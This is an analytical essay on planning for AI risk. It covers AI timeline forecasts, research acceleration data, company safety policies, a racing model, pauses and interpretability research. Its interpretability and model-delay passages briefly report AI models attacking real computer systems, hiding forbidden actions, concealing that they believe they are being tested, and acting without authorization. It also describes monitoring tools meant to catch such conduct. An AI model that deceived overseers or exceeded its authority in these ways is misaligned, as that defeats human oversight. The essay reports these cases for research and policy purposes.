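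*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for actual work. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Two measurements are too few to show that this doubling was a break from gradual progress. Success rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, and a smooth curve of this kind that rose from 23% to 46% in seven months would reach about 71% in the next seven.

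The average also combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case the figures understate the progress.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters expect far too much. At 80% reliability, a common extrapolation from test scores gives a task length 33 times that of OpenAI's real work and 41 times that of Google's. Naam adds that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

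This is the best recent evidence that progress in practice is more gradual than progress on tests. But the delay it implies is shorter than one might think, because if task lengths double every 135 days, they grow 33-fold in under two years. The delay would be much longer if the slower growth that Naam found continues, but four months is a short period to base a plan on.

Overall, the data from 2026 fit a smooth but faster trend better than a sudden jump. Planners can reasonably be more confident that AI will not go from harmless to overwhelming in a single model, but they should be less confident that they will have years to react.

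A smooth curve also doesn't show which abilities will appear at which point. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that level would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Even a fairly accurate forecast of the date wouldn't show which abilities to prepare for.

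### Precautions that cannot wait for a warning

A planner who assumes gradual progress usually stops finishing safeguards in advance. She expects to build monitoring for the next generation of models once she can study those models, and to fix what fails. Finishing safeguards early would waste some work on systems that nobody builds, but it would waste the least on safeguards that depend little on a model's design, such as protection against theft, secure records of what an AI has done, and a tested procedure for shutting it down.

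She may also rely on a warning incident, a small disaster that would frighten governments into acting before a large one. This is easier than persuading them without one. But if capabilities jump, the first serious incident may be the disaster she wanted to prevent. Governments can also be slow to react even to a clear warning, as British rearmament shows.

Companies could set limits in advance, without waiting for an incident. Pachocki proposes that they agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and cross each level only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Agreeing on such limits takes time and trust, and a company that keeps to them may hold back a model that would have done no harm.

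Precautions against a sudden jump in AI progress are harder to drop than most other hedges. If a planner stops funding research on brain-like AI, she may still have time to restart some of it when brain-like AI begins to look promising. She cannot sensibly plan to restore precautions against a sudden jump in the same way, because they are meant for a jump that comes without warning.

In the earlier example of a hedge that costs 4 units and saves 60, the threshold credence is 93.3% if she gets no warning and 86.7% if a warning would let her rebuild half of the hedge.

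Fast but smooth progress can have nearly the same effect. Suppose she expects two years between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself, and her safeguard takes a year to build, so she can safely wait for the sign before she starts. If progress becomes seven times as fast, the two years shrink to about three and a half months, and less than a third of the safeguard would be ready when the danger arrives. In the same example, a hedge that she could have dropped at any level of confidence is now worth keeping until she is about 91% sure that progress will not speed up like this.

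She would also have to notice the sign, and companies do not share everything they know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. OpenAI was much more open about its loss, but it published the figures on 22 November, about nine months after the break. An outsider who had planned to restart her safeguards when the curve steepened would have started that late.

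## The assumption that AGI comes soon, under today's leaders and companies

How much a nine-month delay matters depends on when AGI will arrive. A planner who expects AGI within about four years may also think she knows who will be in charge when it arrives, and therefore which preparations she can drop.

### From dates to names

The argument, as people made it earlier in 2026, starts from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and superintelligence a 50% chance by the end of 2030. On that schedule, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will develop AGI while Donald Trump governs the United States and Xi Jinping governs China, and countries will trust each other less than they have for a generation. A planner who accepts all this can stop preparing for other presidents, other companies and a working system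 of international rules.

Kokotajlo's figures do not support the assumption that Trump will be president when AGI arrives. If the probability rises evenly between the two dates in the forecast, it reaches about 38% when Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. That leaves about a 62% chance that AGI will arrive under a later president or not at all.

The forecast gives only even odds that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. If it does, the chance that Trump will still be president is 38/50, or 76%, which most people would call likely. A planner could easily rely on that 76% and leave out the other half of the forecast, in which AGI does not arrive by then.

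A defender of the argument can reply that the years of development before AGI matter as well as the day it arrives. In December 2026 Trump has about 25 months left in office. That is more than two-thirds of the time left before AGI if it arrives at the end of 2029, and a quarter if it arrives in mid-2035. In that time his administration will make decisions about chip exports, safety rules and the leading companies, and his successor will inherit the results.

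This assumption is a good reason to design most current policy work for the present administration, but a weaker reason to ignore the next one, which may have to decide whether a company can deploy the first AGI. Candidates for president in 2028 will start choosing advisers in 2027, and briefing those advisers takes little effort.

The other political assumptions don't depend on an American election. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, although he is 73. International trust is low, but it could improve faster than people expect. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were dreadful in 1983. In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

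### Two newer forecasts

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a third of the remaining probability falls in 2028, the chance that this happens before Trump leaves office is 57–77%. The team assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so these probabilities would be lower for a planner who thinks governments or companies may slow development.

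A panel of experts surveyed from 20 April to 11 May gave much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put the median at 2047. If the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly over the years until then, the chance that AGI will arrive under Trump is about 4%.

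| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance by 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AGI | 38% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 57–77% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI as the panel defines it | About 4% |

The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. Panellists forecast the date when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. That date could come later than the system itself, because a company could keep its best AI to itself for a year or two, or the panellists could argue for several years about whether it counts.

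These conditions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues set a harder test, requiring AI to beat top experts rather than the 90th percentile. To explain all of the gap, slow sales, high prices and stubborn panellists would have to account for about twenty years. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. The survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel also answered before the autumn's results on ARC-AGI-3. Its slow forecast for AGI could still be right if office work is harder to automate than the software tasks used in tests.

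The November forecast depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

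Both parts of that estimate are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% is a guess, and outsiders can't fully check it because of the redactions in METR's report. If AI were responsible for only 40%, its contribution would fall from 1.7 to about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions.

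Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Lifland's median date for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported feeling somewhat more confident.

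Less than three months later, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had not predicted until five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This doesn't contradict the February finding, because AI can speed up research more than expected while many of its other abilities lag behind.

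Forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public, but a planner can't start and stop a five-year programme every time they do. If she gives equal weight to the November forecast and the expert panel, she gets about a 36% chance that AGI will come under Trump, almost the same as Kokotajlo's earlier figure. Even if she ignores the panel and takes the top of the November range, she has a 23% chance of needing plans for another president. Those plans are worth making if they cost less than 23% of what they would save if she needed them.

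### The three companies

The list of companies is less likely to change than the list of leaders, at least for the next two years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta has far more money than most of its rivals, but in November its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta also has a stronger version that was not included in that score. The same month, Elon Musk admitted that Grok 4.8, from SpaceX's xAI, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. That would not necessarily put xAI in the lead, because its rivals will release new models too.

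China's best open-weight models are some months behind. They are unlikely to be the first AGI, but a few months is a short time if the concern is who will have dangerous AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests what AI can do, has already published an analysis of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. A Chinese group also might not need to catch up on its own. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

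A planner who knows that one of three companies will probably build AGI still doesn't know which one. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. Plans that depend on one careful company being well ahead are therefore much riskier than plans that assume only that one of the three will build AGI.

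The list will also be less reliable for later dates. In December 2021 Anthropic was less than a year old and had no product, and xAI did not exist. A company that will lead in 2035 could now be new and have no product, or not exist yet. The US government might also turn against one of the three.

This hedge can take almost no extra effort. A legislator can write a safety rule that covers every developer above a certain size, instead of three named companies. The rule would then apply to Meta or xAI if either caught up, though it would do little about a stolen model in another country.

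### A similar list from January 2025

Just after Trump returned to office, a writer on AI governance argued that recent events had made many existing strategies obsolete. These events included forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner, the new presidency, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost imitation of it. The writer advised people to give much less weight to any plan that needed several years of work.

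| Judgement in January 2025 | How it looked in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Working with the EU and Britain had become less promising, since Trump would not copy their rules | Britain's AI Security Institute was still testing leading models |
| A national law like SB 1047, a California safety bill vetoed in 2024, was unlikely | Congress had passed none, though the newsletter *Transformer* counted three major proposals |
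| Appealing to the American left was less useful, at least in the near term | Still reasonable for policy before 2029, but weaker for later dates |
| International agreements had to suit Trump | Still true until January 2029 |
| Limits on China's access to chips might not have time to work | After almost two years, China's best open models were still some months behind |
| OpenAI might gain a decisive lead in computing power, so companies like Anthropic looked less like true competitors | Anthropic was one of the leaders |
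| Researchers outside the companies might have little influence | METR had studied Anthropic's internal data, and its findings changed prominent forecasts |
| Public debate largely ignored the risk of extinction | In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

The judgements about Trump have held up best, unsurprisingly, since he is still president. The judgement about Anthropic has held up worst. It was out of date in less than two years, even though the writer could see how much OpenAI and its partners planned to spend. Someone who stopped talking to Anthropic in 2025 because of that judgement would have lost touch with one of the companies now most likely to build AGI.

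The writer did hedge by warning against alienating the left, because they gave a Democrat even odds of winning the presidency in 2028. Combining those odds with Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gives a 31% chance that a Democrat wins in 2028 and takes office before AGI arrives. That is too likely for planners to give up on relations with the left. A few people who maintain good relations with both parties could preserve most of the value of that work.

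### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic, one of the leading companies, has recently cut back research that takes a long time to pay off. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim for a full understanding by breaking networks into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

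Interpretability researchers originally hoped to give a complete account of how models work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper that compares this to turning a finished computer program back into human-readable code. Researchers who could do this might find dangerous behaviour before it occurred, perhaps even in models not yet built. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but a complete account is no longer its main aim.

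This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because the team has urgent work to do. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". A model's written reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

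The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. At any moment, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. They make two copies of the model and train one to describe the list in words and the other to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the original numbers.

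Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers, even if a human reader would misunderstand them, so the team checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

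The change makes sense if AGI is close. Work that produces results by the middle of 2028 could be in time for many of the futures in the November forecast, while a ten-year project would probably finish too late. Most of Lindsey's reasons would also hold if AGI were 25 years away, since companies need to investigate today's incidents either way.

Longer timelines would make the long project more valuable, but the short one would still be worth doing. Suppose a full explanation would take ten years and would be useful only if finished before AGI. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used gave a 24% chance that AGI would come after January 2037, so finishing in time would have to save more than four times the project's cost to make it worthwhile. With Ord's own median of 2038, it would have to save no more than about twice the cost. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of finishing in time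 is about 84%, so saving 1.2 times the cost would be enough.

These figures assume that the project would succeed. If it had a one-in-three chance, each required saving would triple, and even on the panel's late dates, the project would be justified only if success saved more than about 3.6 times the cost. AI might also shorten the ten years by doing much of the research.

Anthropic could restart this work more quickly than most hedges against new kinds of AI, because its researchers still study the insides of networks every day and will keep many of the necessary skills. It would be more worrying if every other group gave up this work at the same time. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, when Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would focus on problems they could solve directly.

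Goodfire, an interpretability company, is still pursuing something closer to the old aim. It argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons seemed to have a single function. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

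Goodfire may not remain independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. OpenAI might give this research more money and access to better models, or it might move the researchers to more urgent problems, as Anthropic did. A funder who takes long timelines seriously could pay a small group at a university to continue the work, so it does not depend on what any one company needs in the next 18 months.

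## The assumption that commercial competition will continue

A company's needs over the next 18 months depend partly on its rivals. Each leading AI company expects the others to keep developing AI, and concludes that slowing down much by itself would leave it behind without making the world safer. A planner who accepts this will not rely on any company to hold back a dangerous system for long. She may also stop preparing for the companies to agree on limits, but that requires the stronger assumption that such an agreement is unlikely.

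### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains the mechanism with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

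Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A team that lowers its safety s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

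s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise they settle at this level, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). All the teams have cut their safety equally, so each still has a 1/n chance of winning, but the risk is higher.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) for µ = 2, which means the luckiest team gains twice as much from capability as it could by abandoning all its precautions.

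| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when there are more teams, and when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. In this example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead runs none.

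Reducing enmity lowers the risks a great deal. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in a race between three teams, the three risks fall from 33%, 50% and 53% to 0%, 25% and 32%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

The leading AI companies are closest to the last column. Anyone can test their released models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining losses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this openness makes the race worse, although they add that secrecy would make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

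The model has no customers, employees or governments, and its teams choose a safety level only once. It therefore leaves out the influence of recruits, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also makes others race by staying at the front.

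Even without such a force, racing teams in the model abandon safety altogether only when capability hardly affects who wins. The model therefore gives a planner good reason to expect fewer precautions than she would like, but little reason to expect that teams will take none.

### Competitors in the companies' safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their expectations about rivals into the policies that govern their most dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also while it develops one at the Critical level.

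In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

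Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, quoting Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The conditions are stricter than the announcement's "may adjust" suggests, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that this hardly raises the overall risk, since criminals can already use the rival's model.

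The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is useful to planners because outsiders should find out if OpenAI ever uses the clause. Its use could then serve as a signpost that competition is weakening safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still citing the April 2025 version in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model as Critical for the first time, because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

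Anthropic started with a firmer promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what its rivals were doing. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

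Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter on its own.

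Anthropic does make two promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

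Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Such a race is likely because the three leading companies are close together. It may also come soon, since the speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic in October was just short of a doubling. Anthropic has said since April that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it has not promised to.

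The two companies rely on the assumption at different times. OpenAI's clause applies only after OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has acted. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in advance because it expected competition to make that hedge useless. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

### How the companies behaved in late 2026

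Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Within months, two companies had each slowed down a little without that help.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. In mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It had also begun to monitor its models much more closely, which took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI describes "great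 cost and delays to frontier research".

In late September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set the company back by weeks.

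OpenAI announced this delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models. Its motives may have been partly political. If so, the delay is weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do once the pressure eases, but it still shows that a company in a close race can respond to outside pressure.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment. This moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*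 (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic might lead by less than a month at the critical moment, so the six-week delay could make it lose first place. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway, because large training runs often start late and only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready in November.

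### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer control. Six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 days. He contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first, which would add up to 360 to 540 days. Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

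Häggström acknowledges that his figure is generous to Anthropic, because he assumes that research stops during each wait. The company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic can do in 14 days with the old model what would take a little over 9 days with the new one, so the wait delays it by less than 5 days. If the new model would make research five times as fast, the delay is about 11 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when a delay is most useful, but even then 14 days is very little.

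A short wait could still be worthwhile if evaluators used it to find a dangerous flaw before the model began to shape its successors. Anthropic would also learn how much a waiting period disrupts its work, which lawmakers would want to know before requiring a longer one. Neither benefit answers Häggström's main objection, which is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

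The racing model gives him some support. If one of three equally matched teams leaves the race, the risk of disaster falls in every column of the earlier table. A team with the motives in the model would never leave, because it would give up its own chance of winning. But the result counts against the idea that a company makes the world less safe by stopping.

Anthropic would reply that the teams are not alike. In the model, they all have the same enmity and the same willingness to take risks, but Anthropic expects the companies that stayed in the race to have weaker safeguards than its own. Whether a unilateral stop would help therefore depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

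### Money

Restraint may become harder as the companies take on larger financial obligations. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay. In a securities filing earlier that month, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take 13 years to bring in enough revenue to match those commitments.

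A company with such commitments must keep growing, and it loses more if a rival takes its customers. In the racing model, this has the same effect as greater enmity, even if the people involved get on well. If the $895 billion were spread evenly over ten years, six weeks would come to about $10 billion.

But delaying a training run does not waste all of that money. Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers or do other research in the meantime. Delaying the release of a finished model is harder to make up for, because customers may leave for a better one. Companies are therefore likely to accept delays in training more readily than delays in release, at least while they are short of computing power.

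Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the stock listing did not prevent restraint in its first two weeks. That is very early to judge, because shareholders who tolerate a delay after a record sale of shares may be less patient after a bad quarter.

### What each version of the assumption lets a planner drop

The events of late 2026 fit the claim that competition will continue. Both companies kept building more capable models, and neither offered to stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's view that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. But the same events contradict the claim that competition rules out any restraint, because companies delayed training, held back a finished model and moved staff to safety work while their rivals were close behind.

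Suppose a planner is 95% sure the leading companies will still be competing when AGI arrives. She is only 60% sure they will refuse any shared limits on their best models, because they have accepted small limits individually but have not yet agreed on large ones. She is 75% sure that if one company paused for six months, its rivals would cancel out the benefit. The costs and savings in the table are guesses, on the same scale as in earlier examples.

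| Hedge | What would make it useless | Her credence in that | Cost | Loss averted if needed | Threshold credence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to merge the leading projects | Companies keep competing | 95% | 1 | 10 | 90% | Drop |
| Antitrust clearance for agreed limits | Companies refuse any shared limits | 60% | 0.2 | 4 | 95% | Keep |
| Shared safety standards | Companies refuse any shared limits | 60% | 1 | 10 | 90% | Keep |
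| A promise to pause alone for six months | Rivals cancel out the benefit | 75% | 4 | 8 | 50% | Drop |

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a court might see an agreement to train models more slowly as such a restriction. Clearance to agree on safety limits could come through an assurance from the authorities or a change in the law. Companies need it only if they remain competitors, so someone who expects competition to continue has more reason to work on getting it. Lawyers and officials may also need many months to settle the terms, and the companies might not have that long if a frightening incident suddenly made them willing to agree.

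Shared standards work similarly. Racing teams can accept the same crash tests and still try to beat each other, because a rule that slows all of them equally does not change who wins. The planner should give up on standards only if she is more than 90% sure that companies will refuse or ignore them. That much confidence would be hard to justify after the delays of 2026.

Competition is a better reason to drop unilateral commitments, but only those that require a large sacrifice. On these figures, a company should promise to pause alone for six months only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that rivals would not cancel out the benefit. A two-week wait requires so little sacrifice that it is worth keeping even if the company is much more confident that rivals would cancel out the benefit.

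A conditional promise can require even less sacrifice. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires almost none while any competitor is careless, and it could prevent a race to the bottom if they are all careful. But it takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each competitor, the chance of getting it for all of them is 64% with two competitors and only 33% with five. Independent inspectors inside the companies could improve those odds without requiring any company to fall behind.

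## How likely a coordinated global pause is

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan that begins with independent inspectors and ends with coordination between governments, including China's. Planners who assume that no global pause will come expect the last step to fail, and they may well be right. But people use "pause" to mean several things, some of which had begun by December 2026.

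### Four versions

A *pause* is an agreed halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, while *pacing* means deliberately slowing that development. Proposals also differ in who has to agree.

| Version | Who has to act | What they would do | Nearest thing to it by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Every government whose companies could build frontier AI | Stop making AI more capable and let others check | Amodei's support, if China joined |
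| US–China agreement | Two governments | Anything from banning a few dangerous uses to limiting the speed of progress | A channel for discussing AI incidents |
| Mandatory national pacing | One government | Make its own companies slow down | Proposals in Congress |
| Voluntary pacing | Companies | Delay training or release | Delays of a few weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic |

An argument against one kind of pause may not apply to another. Distrust between the United States and China is a good reason to doubt that they will agree to a halt, but Congress could still require American companies to wait a month between models. The profit motive makes long voluntary delays unlikely, but it matters less if a law delays every company equally. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to hold back a model isn't evidence that a global halt is achievable.

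Journalists also confuse a pause with a slowdown. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that American technology giants are advocating a pause, although their leaders endorsed only slower development that autumn.

### From the 2023 letter to the July statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading company agreed to stop. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

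Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. This objection is reasonable if the time was meant for laboratory research, but weaker if it was meant for passing laws and training inspectors, which takes years and does not require a dangerous model to study.

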